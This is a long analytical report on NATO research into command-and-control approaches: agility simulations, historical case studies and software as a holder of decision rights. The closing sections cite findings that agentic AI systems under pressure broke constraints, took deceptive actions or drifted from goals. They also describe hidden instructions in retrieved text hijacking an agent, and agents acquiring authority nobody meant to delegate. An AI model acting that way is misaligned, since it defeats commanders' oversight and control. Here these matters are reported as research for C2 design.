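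This explanation is plausible, but the measures could also be flawed. An edge team in which one member collects everyone's factoids would look like a star network even if all 17 members reached their own conclusions. To find out, the researchers would need to know who adopted whose answers as well as who messaged whom.

The results also show how much a measured position depends on the method. In ELICIT-IDA, a team in which everyone holds decision rights scores 1 on that axis, regardless of how its members behave. The network method could give the same team a much lower score if everyone relied on one person. The first score reflects the rights that the experimenter granted, and the second is a guess from message traffic about who was influential. Neither shows whose judgement prevailed when two members disagreed, which also matters when one of them is a machine.

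### Intended and actual positions

An organization's intended position is the one its leaders or designers planned, and its actual position is the one its behaviour shows. The two can differ because a network fails, people are too busy to use it, or they keep working in their usual way. Since the axes have no common unit, reporting the gap as three separate differences is more informative than reporting it as one distance.

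Suppose the invented hierarchy's intended position is (0.29, 0.60, 0.34), and then part of its network fails. People repeat messages and try other routes, so the number of posts, retrievals and shares rises from 144 to 225 and the interaction score rises to 0.75. Fewer factoids get through, and the information score falls to 0.20. The gap between the actual and intended positions is 0 on decision rights, +0.15 on interaction and −0.14 on information. The organization is struggling, but on the interaction axis alone it seems to have become more network-enabled. In simulations by NATO's SAS-085, interaction also tended to become more frequent as conditions got worse.

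SAS-085 tested whether approaches nearer the edge are better at keeping their intended positions in the space. For each approach, it plotted the interaction and information scores from every circumstance it had simulated, such as a damaged network or misleading information. It then measured the area of the smallest convex outline around the points. The areas did not differ significantly between approaches.

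Results differed between experiments. In ELICIT-IDA, edge C2 covered an area of 0.001 and collaborative C2 covered 0.013, but in PANOPEA edge C2 covered 0.036 and collaborative C2 covered 0.006. The model's adjusted average for conflicted C2 was slightly below zero, which is impossible for an area. With so few experiments and such different circumstances, the result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that all approaches drift equally.

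The area is also an imperfect measure of the gap, because it shows how much an organization's position varies, not how far it is from the intended one. A staff that ignored its new procedures in the same way every day would have a large gap despite its tiny area.

The simulations could not reveal a gap between the decision rights people have on paper and those they exercise, because the experimenters set the decision-rights score at the start of each run and nothing could change it afterward. In a real organization, the score might change considerably. A brigade commander may tell battalion commanders to choose their own routes and find that they still call for approval. A staff officer may begin to settle questions that the commander thinks are reserved for the commander.

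There is some evidence of a gap in human organizations. *Combining social network analysis and the NATO Approach Space to define agility* applies the network method to a large military command post exercise, in which staffs practise running an operation. It reports "a marked disparity" between where the organization thought it should be and where it was. The organization's functions also differed in how many areas of the cube they occupied. Walker and Stanton also analysed a command post exercise in *Measuring Dimensions of Command and Control Using Social Network Analysis*. They found bottlenecks at interfaces and attributed the agility and tempo they observed to the people taking part.

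This matters for the design of C2 systems because it suggests that installing a network and writing new procedures won't necessarily move an organization to the intended position. But an exercise is only one setting, and the measured position depends on the same uncertain link between messages and decision rights as in the ELICIT analysis, so part of the disparity could come from the measuring method.

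Alberts and Hayes warned against placing organizations in the space where they think they are, which implies that commanders may mistake the approach they intended for the one in operation. For example, a commander who has delegated a decision and hears nothing more about it may assume that subordinates are now making it, when they are waiting for guidance or following the old routine.

None of these studies establishes whether commanders usually make this mistake. The simulated organizations had no beliefs about their own C2. The command post exercise compared the organization's actual position with where it thought it should be, and a commander can know that a headquarters is falling short of its plans. To test the claim, researchers would have to ask commanders at many headquarters, during operations and without showing them the data, which approach they believed was in use, then compare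 their answers with an independent measurement. They would also need a measure of decision rights that doesn't rely on the organization chart or message counts, such as a record of who made each important decision and who could have overruled it.

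## Whether position in the space predicts success

An organization's position in the cube is worth measuring only if it is related to results. NATO's SAS-085 group looked for a connection in eight past operations and in simulations, where the same organization could face many circumstances under different C2 approaches. It concluded that the evidence substantially validated its theory of C2 agility, though some of its results support this conclusion much better than others.

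### Agility as a share of circumstances

Since success in a single mission reveals little about C2, SAS-085 measured how many different circumstances an approach could cope with. The set of circumstances is the endeavor space, and an approach's agility score is the share of that space in which the organization succeeds:

A = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)/N

Here N is the number of circumstances, and each s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Some of the simulations also allowed partial success, with values between 0 and 1.

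Suppose the river and the radios in the flooded valley can each be in three states. The table shows which of three approaches would get everyone out in time. The entries are invented.

| River | Radios working | Radios unreliable | Radios dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | De-conflicted, collaborative, edge | De-conflicted, collaborative, edge | De-conflicted |
| Rising | Collaborative, edge | Collaborative, edge | None |
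| Breaking its banks | Edge | None | None |

De-conflicted C2 succeeds in three of the nine circumstances, so its agility score is 0.33. Collaborative C2 succeeds in four, for a score of 0.44, and edge C2 in five, for 0.56. If the collective could use all three and picked one that worked whenever there was one, it would succeed in six and score 0.67. It would get the same score with only de-conflicted and edge C2, because collaborative C2 never succeeds where edge C2 fails.

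The score depends heavily on which circumstances the analyst includes. Without the column for dead radios, edge C2 would score 5/6, or 0.83, and the other approaches would add nothing. The formula also weights every circumstance equally, whether the radios fail once a week or once in ten years, so a score of 0.56 doesn't mean a 56 per cent chance of success in the next flood.

### Results from six simulations

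Alberts, Bernier and Manso (2013), in *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility*, calculated agility scores for the six SAS-085 simulations. ELICIT-IDA had the largest endeavor space, with 108 circumstances that combined three levels of network damage, four kinds of problem, three levels of irrelevant information and three levels of cognitive complexity. IMAGE had 54 circumstances, such as a severe crisis with many rebels and a missing organization.

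NATO's report gives a total of 231 circumstances, but the numbers in its table add up to 281. The error is probably in the entry of 54 for WISE, the British land model. An entry of 4 would make the total correct, and it would match the smallest number of circumstances that Alberts and colleagues mention for any simulation.

| Approach | ELICIT-IDA | ELICIT-TRUST | abELICIT | IMAGE | WISE | PANOPEA | Adjusted average |
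|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | – | 0.04 | – | 0.39 | – | – | 0.09 |
| De-conflicted | 0.06 | 0.06 | – | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Coordinated | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.54 | – | – | 0.20 |
| Collaborative | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Edge | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.59 |

In every simulation, a more networked approach scored at least as high as a less networked one. Edge C2 was significantly more agile than collaborative C2, and both were significantly more agile than the three simpler approaches, which did not differ significantly from one another. But even edge C2 succeeded in only a third of the circumstances in abELICIT.

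The researchers ran 908 combinations of approach and circumstance, but their main statistical test used only the 21 agility scores in the table, and half of the simulations were versions of ELICIT. The consistent order of the scores is impressive, but the evidence is much weaker than the number of runs suggests.

The simulations tested eight of SAS-085's twelve hypotheses, and the table gives the results. The group left the other four to its case studies.

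| Hypothesis | Simulation result |
|---|---|
| 1. The five approaches occupy distinct regions of the cube | Supported |
| 2. No approach is always the most appropriate | Supported by one of two tests |
| 3. Harder circumstances call for more networked approaches, and some circumstances for less networked ones | Supported by visual inspection |
| 4. More networked approaches are more agile | Strongly supported |
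| 5. All three dimensions correlate positively with agility | Supported for two dimensions; interaction had a negative coefficient |
| 6. More networked approaches keep their intended positions better | Not supported |
| 7. Balanced approaches are more agile | Supported in one simulation |
| 8. Being better at changing approach increases agility | Not tested |
| 9. A more mature organization is more agile than its most agile single approach | Statistically significant, but a very small gain |
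| 10. Changing approach requires self-monitoring | Not tested |
| 11. Six enablers account for all observed agility | Not tested |
| 12. Each enabler correlates positively with agility | Not tested |

The six enablers are responsiveness, versatility, flexibility, resilience, innovativeness and adaptability.

### Other differences between the simulated approaches

The strong result for the fourth hypothesis doesn't show why networked approaches did better. The experimenters usually changed several things at once, and some of the changes were not part of the C2 approach.

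In the WISE simulation, a British brigade had to clear insurgents from a city. Under de-conflicted C2, each battlegroup had its own area, and the brigade's units did not pool their artillery. Under collaborative C2, they pooled it and could talk directly to neighbouring units. The experimenters also relaxed the rules of engagement for the collaborative brigade because they reasoned that better information would make it more certain of its targets. The collaborative brigade scored 0.42 for agility, compared with 0.21 for the de-conflicted one, but the simulation can't show how much of the difference came from the freedom to shoot sooner.

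IMAGE gave collaborative C2 a better planning method. Under conflicted C2, each organization moved units to the most troubled provinces and then chose an activity for each unit that did not move. The de-conflicted and coordinated versions used the same method but took some account of other organizations' activities. Under collaborative C2, the software considered every combination of locations and activities and kept those with the greatest effect. Ten units that could each go to five provinces and do four things there would have 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, combinations. A real planning staff couldn't examine them all, however well its members worked together. The scenario's designers also made cooperation improve the chances of success considerably. They thought this was realistic, and it may well be, but it means the result partly follows from an assumption.

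In abELICIT, the definition of success also varied between approaches. This can't fully explain the advantage of edge C2, because edge C2 still did far better than the rest in ELICIT-IDA, which used the same standard for every approach.

SAS-085 expected that using several simulations would reduce such problems, since errors in different models should partly cancel out. Random errors would, but in both WISE and IMAGE the more networked approach had the extra advantages, so combining the simulations would leave much of the bias in place.

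A defender of edge C2 could reply that better information is part of the approach, so a test without it wouldn't be a test of edge C2. That is fair if the question is whether an organization should adopt delegation, contact and shared information together, but it doesn't show what delegation contributes by itself.

Alberts and Vassiliou (2015), in *The Quest for Key Information*, come closer to separating these effects. They used ELICIT with software agents to compare hierarchical, coordinated, collaborative and edge organizations. Each faced four problems, which differed in where the important facts first arrived. In the easiest, every fact arrived at the branch that needed it. In the hardest, which they called a complex endeavour, more than half arrived elsewhere.

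The hierarchy succeeded only at the easiest problem, while the collaborative version succeeded at everything except the complex endeavour. Alberts and Vassiliou also tried four policies on sharing information, such as whether agents should post a fact immediately or evaluate it first, but none enabled the hierarchy to solve a harder problem.

The researchers say the three non-edge organizations had the same centralized decision rights. If so, the collaborative version did better than the hierarchy because of its extra contact and information, not delegation. Another passage is less clear, as it says the collaborative version allocated rights to its functional branches. The edge organization differed from the hierarchy on all three dimensions. Its members also processed every fact they received, while members of the hierarchy ignored about a fifth of theirs.

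This version of ELICIT always produces the same result from the same settings, so the researchers needed only one run for each combination. The experiment therefore shows how these agents behave under these rules. The result seems almost inevitable, because an organization can't complete a task that requires facts to cross between branches if its branches can't exchange enough of them. This is useful for diagnosing a real headquarters, provided that someone can establish where its important information arrives.

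The software agents in SAS-085's simulations also never had to persuade a reluctant colleague or deal with a commander who resented losing authority. Reluctance and resentment are major obstacles to edge C2 in practice, and they might reduce its advantage considerably.

As in the earlier NATO work, some of the researchers were testing their own theory. Alberts chaired SAS-085 and co-wrote all four follow-up papers discussed in this section. The results have some independence because teams from five countries supplied the simulations, but those teams configured the approaches from the same NATO descriptions. In a more independent replication, outsiders would choose the task and the measure of success before anyone knew which approach would do better on them.

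### Position and balance

SAS-085 also tried to predict agility from the three coordinates. Bernier, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *Coping with Degraded or Denied Environments in the C2 Approach Space*, used the average position of each approach in each simulation, which gave them 21 points. Their best linear equation was:

A = 0.030 + 0.460r − 0.269p + 0.274i

As before, r, p and i are the scores for decision rights, patterns of interaction and distribution of information. The equation accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in agility. A curved version accounted for 71 per cent, but it had seven adjustable parameters and only 21 points to fit, so some improvement was to be expected.

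The invented hierarchy at (0.29, 0.60, 0.34) has a predicted agility of 0.10. Doubling its decision-rights score to 0.58 would raise the prediction to 0.23. Halving its interaction score to 0.30 would also raise the prediction, to 0.18, but that is hardly a reason to reduce communication.

Bernier and colleagues sensibly attributed the negative coefficient partly to their interaction scores, which ignored the quality of contacts. Interaction also helps distribute information, so an equation that holds the distribution of information constant leaves out much of the benefit of interaction. Beyond a certain point, more messages only cause delay and extra work.

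The coefficients for interaction and information could also easily be due to chance. Both had a p-value of 0.22, and the researchers accepted anything below 0.25 instead of the usual 0.05. Only the coefficient for decision rights, with a p-value of 0.01, would have met the usual threshold.

Bernier and colleagues treated decision rights as a possible cause because the experimenters had controlled them. But the experimenters set decision rights, the network and access to information together as parts of each approach. The regression can adjust for measured differences in contact and information, but not for unmeasured ones, such as the collaborative version's better planning method in IMAGE. The large coefficient for decision rights may therefore include the effects of other changes.

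Networked approaches were no better at keeping their intended positions, so Bernier and colleagues concluded that their advantage came from their average position in the space. If so, an edge organization can lose some contact and information and still have more of both than a hierarchy has under good conditions.

The seventh hypothesis is about balance, meaning that an organization that delegates a decision should also give the person making it the contacts and information the decision requires. Alberts, Bernier and colleagues (2013) tested this with ELICIT-IDA in *C2 Approaches*. Runs within 0.05 of a diagonal line through the cube averaged 82 per cent of the maximum effectiveness for their approach, and runs further away averaged 36 per cent.

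This is weaker support for balance than it looks, because the researchers had moved the line. They had planned to draw it through the intended positions of the four approaches, but found that these were not the most effective ones, so they redrew it through the average of the best-performing positions for each approach. Runs close to positions chosen for their good results would tend to have good results, whether or not those positions were balanced. A fair test of the redrawn line would have needed a new set of runs.

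Even the runs further from the line were fairly close to it, at an average distance of 0.09. A corner of the cube such as (1, 0, 0) is about 0.82 from a straight diagonal, so we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about a force that shares information widely but keeps all its decisions at headquarters.

Another of the paper's results suggests that moving further from the near corner isn't always an improvement. Each approach had two variants, one in which agents posted facts on websites and sent them directly to one another, and one in which they only posted them. The post-only variants were closer to the near corner, but all except one had higher agility scores than their counterparts. The most effective positions within an approach generally combined more information with less interaction. Alberts and colleagues warned against inferring a simple causal relationship between position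 and agility.

### The value of having several approaches

The maturity model assumes that organizations benefit from having several approaches and choosing among them. In the analysis of the six simulations, Alberts and colleagues tested this by scoring each maturity level. For each circumstance, they used the best result from any approach available at that level. This amounts to assuming that the organization always chooses correctly and switches immediately, without any loss.

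| Maturity level | Adjusted average agility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.52 |

Levels 4 and 5 were significantly more agile than the lower levels, as the model predicts. But the scores closely resembled those for single approaches, so the researchers compared each level with its most networked approach alone. Having the other approaches as well added only 0.3 per cent of the endeavor space on average, so almost all the benefit of a higher level came from its most networked approach.

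The published figures don't fully agree. In ELICIT-IDA, the level 5 score is 0.61 and the edge score is 0.55, a difference of 6 percentage points, but the table of differences lists only 1.4. The average also includes levels 1 and 2, which have one approach each and so could not gain from switching. Leaving them out would raise the average gain to roughly 0.5 per cent, still very small.

The result also limits what a third or fourth approach could add. Any pair that includes the most networked approach must score at least as high as that approach alone and no higher than all four together. In these simulations those two scores were close, so such a pair would do almost as well as the full set.

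This weakens SAS-065's case for a larger set of approaches, which was that different situations call for different ones. In the simulations, an organization that always used its most networked approach would have succeeded nearly as often as one that always chose the best one for the situation. This seems to favour an idea that SAS-065 rejected, that every organization should move toward edge C2.

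Alberts and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. Many of the circumstances were harder or easier versions of the same problem, so an approach that handled the hard version would usually handle the easy one. A more varied set might have included problems that defeat edge C2 but not simpler approaches, as the dead radios do in the valley. The simulations also had no way for an organization to notice trouble coming and switch approaches early. These are reasonable explanations for why the benefit might not have appeared, but they aren't evidence that it exists.

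The researchers also left out costs, which provide a better argument for keeping simpler approaches. NATO's report tested in two ways whether the most networked approach was always the most appropriate, and found that simpler ones often did as well but seldom did better. When ties counted in favour of the most networked approach, another approach was best in an average of only 5 per cent of circumstances, which was not significantly different from zero. When ties counted in favour of the simplest approach, the average was about a third, which was significant.

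In PANOPEA, for example, edge C2 succeeded in 63 per cent of circumstances but was the simplest approach that worked in only 16 per cent. De-conflicted C2 was enough in 13 per cent, and collaborative C2 was the simplest that worked in 35 per cent. Suppose a mission takes 2 units of resources under de-conflicted C2, 5 under collaborative C2 and 10 under edge C2. Using the simplest approach that works would take an average of about 5.6 units for each mission that can succeed, compared with 10 if edge C2 were always used.

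The costs here are invented, and the saving would have to cover training people in three approaches and switching between them. Misjudging which approach a mission needs could also turn a success into a failure. If the real savings are large enough, they give an organization a good reason to develop more than one approach, but the simulations give it little reason to expect many more successes.

Alberts and Vassiliou nevertheless interpreted their later experiment as support for developing several approaches. Much as in the earlier experiments, the collaborative organization succeeded at every problem the hierarchy could solve. To show that the hierarchy was also worth keeping, they would have needed to show that it needed fewer resources or find a problem it handled better.

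### Evidence from past operations

Case studies include the people and politics that simulations leave out, but they make it much harder to isolate the effect of C2. According to Alberts and colleagues, SAS-065 attributed the lack of success in particular operations to an inability to adopt a suitable approach, which in every such case was a more networked one. The group blamed this inability on poor trust, incompatible systems and cultural differences, especially between soldiers and civilians.

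The gap between soldiers and police in Bosnia fits this account, and in Kosovo NATO troops at least addressed it. But the two missions differed in many other ways, and neither shows what would have happened under another approach. The US Stryker brigades had better-connected vehicles and extra training, and either could have improved their results without a change in decision rights.

Local authorities in Aceh are an exception in the tsunami ratings. They worked together closely, but their rescue work achieved little because they had no resources and no links to other districts.

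Katrina provides clearer evidence that communication failures can do harm. Alberts and Vassiliou recount that the commander of the military task force told the National Guard to cancel a plan to evacuate the Superdome, but didn't tell FEMA, the federal emergency agency, which was about to carry it out. This delayed the evacuation by at least a day. The mayor of New Orleans also declared the convention center a refuge without telling federal agencies. By the time they found out two days later, about 19,000 people were stranded there without supplies.

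A single telephone call might have prevented either failure. The two cases are evidence for better contact between organizations, but coordinated C2 would have been enough to provide it, so they don't show that anyone needed edge C2.

SAS-085's eight cases included a cyber attack on Estonia in 2007, the Haiti earthquake of 2010 and the United Nations mission during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. SAS-085 describes the force in Rwanda, led by the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, as small and poorly equipped. The mission as a whole failed, and extremists murdered up to 800,000 people, but the case-study team still found several examples of C2 agility.

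The most persuasive example is the evacuation of foreign nationals. Dallaire approved new rules that let his troops disarm fighters and let local commanders decide how much force to use. The evacuation succeeded within days. Delegation probably helped, but several foreign powers also sent troops, and Dallaire was seeking a truce to keep the evacuation routes safe.

The team also credited Dallaire with agility for his response when New York told him to prepare to withdraw. He proposed keeping a small force instead, and the Security Council eventually agreed to leave 270 troops. According to the notes, this saved about 30,000 people under the mission's protection. The decision was very important, but Dallaire obtained it by sending an argument up the chain of command and waiting for an answer, which people can also do in a traditional hierarchy.

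Other examples use the model's terms loosely. The mission used a different approach with each national contingent, including conflicted C2 with the Bangladeshi one, and the team counted this as agility. But Dallaire had not chosen conflicted C2 to suit the situation. The Bangladeshi government had ordered its contingent to stop taking risks, and the contingent's commander ignored the mission's requests for help.

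The team also classified Dallaire's decision to protect Rwanda's prime minister without first consulting New York as a move toward edge C2. But a commander who acts alone in an emergency does not create the shared understanding and widely distributed rights of an edge collective. The decision was outside the mission's mandate, and there was no time to discuss it. Attackers captured and killed the ten Belgian soldiers he sent, the prime minister also died, and Belgium withdrew its contingent a week later. The decision may still have been right given what Dallaire knew.

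Rwanda is also a weak test of the hypotheses about enablers. The team found examples of responsiveness, innovation, flexibility and adaptation, but none of versatility or resilience. It listed the proposal to keep a reduced force under both responsiveness and adaptation, and Dallaire's use of the media under both innovation and flexibility. If one action can count for several enablers, an analyst can easily trace any success to at least one of them, so the claim that the six cover every case is hard to refute.

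SAS-085 gave priority to complex operations when it chose its cases and simulations, which made sense for a group concerned with NATO's hardest missions. But according to the theory, networked C2 should do best in these operations, so simpler approaches had fewer chances to do better.

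## Treating machines as holders of decision rights

In the ELICIT simulations, NATO's researchers used software agents as stand-ins for people and did not ask which decisions a real force leaves to its software. Alberts took up that question in 2017. He wrote that earlier C2 research had mentioned autonomous systems but had never made them part of the problem to be solved. He wanted analysts to consider machines as possible holders of decision rights.

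### Delegation by design

Whoever writes a program for a task must decide in advance how it will choose in each kind of case. Once a force starts using the program, the people on duty no longer make those choices. Alberts considers this a delegation of decision rights, whether or not anybody calls it one. An operator who switches the program on, or lets it handle more cases, is also delegating.

Suppose the radio network in the flooded valley can't carry every message at busy times. Its software sends medical requests first, position reports second and supply requests last. A programmer set these priorities years ago for a different customer. When the relief agency's request for drinking water waits forty minutes behind routine position reports, the software has determined whose need comes first. No order issued in the valley mentions the software's role, so a chart of decision rights drawn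 from those orders would leave it out.

Alberts thought that C2 planners generally overlooked software embedded in networks. They paid more attention to physical robots, which armed forces at the time usually kept under some form of direct human control. People had long assumed that such software had little autonomy because it followed fixed rules, and Alberts wanted researchers to check how much it had in practice.

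One of Alberts's own examples, the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, supports his view. A 1995 description that he quotes includes automated recommendations to each unit about what to engage, based on calculations for the whole force, so software was already contributing to decisions about firing. Dependence on such software has since grown. In *Agile Multi-Domain Command and Control*, Alberts (2020) found it hard to imagine a military operation that would not rely on cyber capabilities, which he took to include intelligent software and autonomous functions in weapons.

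NATO's SAS-143 research group took up the idea to some extent. One of its four subgroups worked on "non-human intelligent collaborators", according to *SAS 143 Plenary*. The group's diagram of multi-domain C2 also included the mix of humans and such collaborators.

The extension doesn't fit the model's definition of a decision right perfectly, because the definition requires that others accept the right. Nobody in the valley accepts that the radio software should decide whose need comes first, because nobody knows that it does. Using the network counts as acceptance only if we stretch the word. It is clearer to say that the software holds exercised authority, meaning that it in fact determines the decision. It also holds an odd kind of formal authority, which comes from a design that nobody in the valley has read.

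### Override as part of autonomy

Alberts defines autonomy as the freedom to operate without external control or influence. To apply the idea to C2, he looks at which decisions a machine has been given and whether anyone can override them, either by a veto before the machine acts or a correction afterward. These two features can vary independently.

| Decisions delegated | Someone can override | Nobody can override |
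|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A program assigns radio frequencies, and an operator can change them | The radio software ranks messages by a fixed rule |
| Broad | A program assigns every boat, and a dispatcher can recall any of them | The same program has lost contact with the dispatcher |

The boat program becomes more autonomous when its link to the dispatcher fails, even though its code hasn't changed and nobody has decided to trust it more. While the link works, the dispatcher can give the program more or less freedom during the operation, much as a commander can with a subordinate.

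An override also creates work for the dispatcher, who needs information to monitor the boats and must know the job well enough to take over. Alberts cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* to argue that automating a process does not free people from having to stay engaged with it. They need training and practice for the times when they must step in, and even then they may not supervise effectively.

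*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, defines authority as which decisions a system may make, and autonomy as how independently it carries them out. Alberts's concept of autonomy combines the two. Separating them helps describe cases like the boat program, which has authority over the whole fleet but little autonomy if the dispatcher must approve each move. The radio software has very little authority but exercises it with complete autonomy.

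### What the automation scales leave out

Engineers were grading automation long before this. Alberts examines a ten-level scale from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At one end of the scale, a person makes every decision and takes every action; at the other, the computer does both. In between, the computer might offer a list of options, select one, or act unless a person vetoes its choice.

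He found this insufficient for C2 because it doesn't distinguish kinds of decisions, the interactions they require or the information they need. Suppose two programs each choose a landing place and send a boat there unless the dispatcher objects. One receives the river gauges and both contingents' positions, and it can message the crews. The other has yesterday's map and can contact only the dispatcher. They are at the same level of automation, but they differ greatly in interaction and information, two of the three dimensions, and the second is much more likely to choose a landing place that has flooded.

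The complaint about kinds of decisions is a little unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who also divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer could automate each to a different extent, but this still wouldn't establish whether the machine can reach the information it needs.

NASA engineers made a similar division for a crewed spacecraft. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle*, Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003) complained that the existing literature treated complete autonomy as the goal of every system, whereas they wanted to find the right level for each function. Their eight-level scale applies separately to observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the four steps of the "OODA loop" devised by the American strategist John Boyd. A spacecraft might gather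 data with no human help but need explicit approval before it acts. Eight levels for each of four functions give 4,096 possible profiles.

Alberts considered this scale closer to C2, since many people associate C2 with Boyd's loop. He didn't criticize it separately, but two of his general objections apply. The first is that, to fit the approach space, a scale must cover the interactions between people and machines and the access to information that their tasks require. NASA's scale specifies who gathers and filters data, but not who must be connected to whom for this to work. The second is that all the scales consider a single machine working with an unspecified number of people.

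That second limitation becomes serious as the number of machines grows. Three people and four programs form 21 pairs: 3 between people, 12 between a person and a program, and 6 between programs. A scale for one machine and its human partners leaves out the 6 pairs between programs. Alberts expected future forces to include teams made up entirely of machines, and such a scale would leave out every pair in those teams.

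He then offered a table of his own, given here in slightly different words.

| Degree of autonomy | Override | Monitoring | Access to information and communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Not applicable | Extensive |
| Conditional | Conditional | Focused | Extensive |
| Functional | Hands off, exceptions only | Limited, continuous | Appropriate |
| Limited functional plus | Hands off | Continuous | Limited |
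| Limited functional | Hands on | Continuous | Limited |
| None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Some sensors of its own and some communications |

The machine needs more access toward the top of the table because people supply less of what it lacks. This improves on the ten-level scale, which would let a designer raise a machine's autonomy without considering what it can find out. People also monitor less continuously toward the top, but their work doesn't necessarily get easier. Alberts expected the number of variables that need monitoring to grow with autonomy.

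Alberts's table omits the decisions delegated, which he had made part of autonomy, so it has no row for the radio software. Nobody can override that software, which suggests full autonomy, but it needs almost no information and makes one trivial kind of choice. Alberts described traditional embedded software as having limited autonomy and no dynamic override, but his table doesn't include that combination. The last column also combines interaction and information, so an analyst can't use it to find a position in the cube.

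He seems to have regarded the table as a starting point. He called for a classification that would separate choosing among existing alternatives from decisions where someone has to generate them. It would also consider uncertainty and how much analysis the incoming information needs. Software can handle a great many decisions if they are simple, so the type of decision matters more than the number. Nobody had yet worked out how capable software must be for each degree of autonomy, and his paper reports no experiment on it.

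### Humans and machines compared in 2017

In *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?*, Kott and Alberts (2017) discussed which C2 functions machines might perform well. They started from the existing good practice that whoever holds a decision right should have the competence, contacts and information to use it. To apply this to machines, designers would first need to know the machines' strengths and weaknesses. The table summarizes the comparison.

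| Function | Human weaknesses | Machine strengths | Machine weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Vague intent, unspoken assumptions, personal agendas | Keeping to stated goals, exposing inconsistent ones | Needing formal goals; negotiating roles and building trust |
| Control | Overload, disorientation, waiting for approval | Adjusting quickly, overturning earlier decisions | Acting too fast for people to understand or trust |
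| Sensemaking | Slow work, favourite sources, office politics | Handling large volumes rigorously and without bias | Missing clever deceptions, explaining their reasoning |
| Execution | Coordination that sometimes fails | None given | Grasping unstated preferences, negotiating over resources |

They thought machines "may shine" at control but would do rather poorly at arranging roles and relationships, which is part of command. The American concept of mosaic warfare divides the work similarly, with people commanding and software controlling.

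The comparison was a reasonable judgment for 2017, but it had little evidence behind it. It set human weaknesses familiar from real headquarters against machine strengths that were mostly predictions about systems that did not yet exist, which tends to favour the machines.

Some of the predictions are outdated. Kott and Alberts expected people to find it "difficult and infuriating" to state their intent as formally as machines would require. Systems built on language models now accept a goal in ordinary language and work out the intermediate steps. The commander no longer has to write a formal specification, but can also give the machine a vague goal. The software then has to interpret what the commander left unsaid, a problem that formal goals would have avoided.

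A commander can also no longer assume that a machine will keep to its stated goals just because it has no career to advance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) reviews research on agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue an assigned goal without instructions for each step. Several studies it cites found that such systems can drift from their goals during long tasks or under pressure. In one set of tests that applied pressure, many leading models broke their constraints or took deceptive actions.

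These systems are also less consistent than Kott and Alberts expected. A language model can give different answers to the same input, even with settings that users expect to prevent this. Small differences carry forward over a long task. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of differing from a previous run, the chance of at least one difference would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real steps aren't independent, because each uses the results of earlier ones. Richard and colleagues imagine two staffs who give a planning system identical information and receive different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake.

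The predictions about explanation and negotiation are harder to assess. A language model can produce a fluent account of its reasoning and discuss who should do what, which few people would have expected of military software in 2017. But Richard and colleagues report that methods for explaining AI systems often give only partial understanding, and that explanations sometimes make people rely on a system too much. So commanders' ability to know why a machine did something may have improved much less than the machine's ability to talk about it.

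Other parts of the comparison have held up well. Machines still adjust faster than people can follow. Kott and Alberts also warned that an intruder could corrupt what a machine perceives or decides, and with agentic systems there is a new way to do this, by hiding instructions in text that the system retrieves while working. The system may then follow them as if its operator had given them.

### How agentic systems may shift all three dimensions

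In June 2026, the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme that will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard and colleagues argue that introducing agentic systems into C2 shifts all three dimensions of the approach space at once, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so". They link each shift to something that makes the systems useful.

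Decision rights shift when a system chooses its own sources. In one scenario, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea for a group of ships. It chooses whether to query radar, aircraft or submarine sensors based on where it estimates the picture has gaps, so it partly determines what the commander will know. It also assesses whether the picture is complete, so it might miss a gap and never search for the missing information.

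It is debatable whether this amounts to a decision right. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Meaningful Human Command* that a system that only combines sensor data into a picture doesn't make or recommend a decision about what to do. It influences the commander, but so does every other piece of information. The two views are compatible if the analyst specifies which decision is meant. Unlike a display that shows every available feed, the maritime agent chooses where to look, and others work from the result. It therefore holds a right over the collection of information, but this doesn't give it a right over where the ships go.

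Patterns of interaction change when an agent delegates. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system with three subagents, one each for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. An orchestrating program combines their outputs, which staff officers used to do by talking to one another. Each subagent may produce a sound plan, but the plans may assume different timetables or different positions for the same units. Officers might have caught the conflict in conversation, and the system removes that check.

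The distribution of information changes when an agent keeps a memory. An officer taking over the watch can inherit everything the maritime system has retained from earlier shifts, which could be a great help because people forget things at handovers. But the system also passes on its own inferences without separating them from observations, so the new officer may see a ship's position on the screen and have no way to know whether a sensor detected it or the system inferred it.

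Changing a system's access can also shift authority. In another scenario, a system that allocates forces uses the same function to transfer a maintenance unit and to remove the unit protecting the main attack an hour before it begins. A commander would probably treat these as very different decisions. If the software's permissions don't distinguish between them, the system has authority over everything its tools can do, including decisions no commander meant to delegate.

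This goes further than Alberts's claim that designers delegate decision rights. The design of a fixed program usually shows what the program may decide, but an agentic system can accumulate memory and may gain tools or subagents after it is approved. In a coalition, for example, connecting one country's system to a shared orchestrator creates new lines of communication between national staffs. The engineers may see this as a technical integration, even though no national authority has considered who should communicate with whom. Perhaps nobody chose the resulting C2 approach, even though someone decided to install each part.

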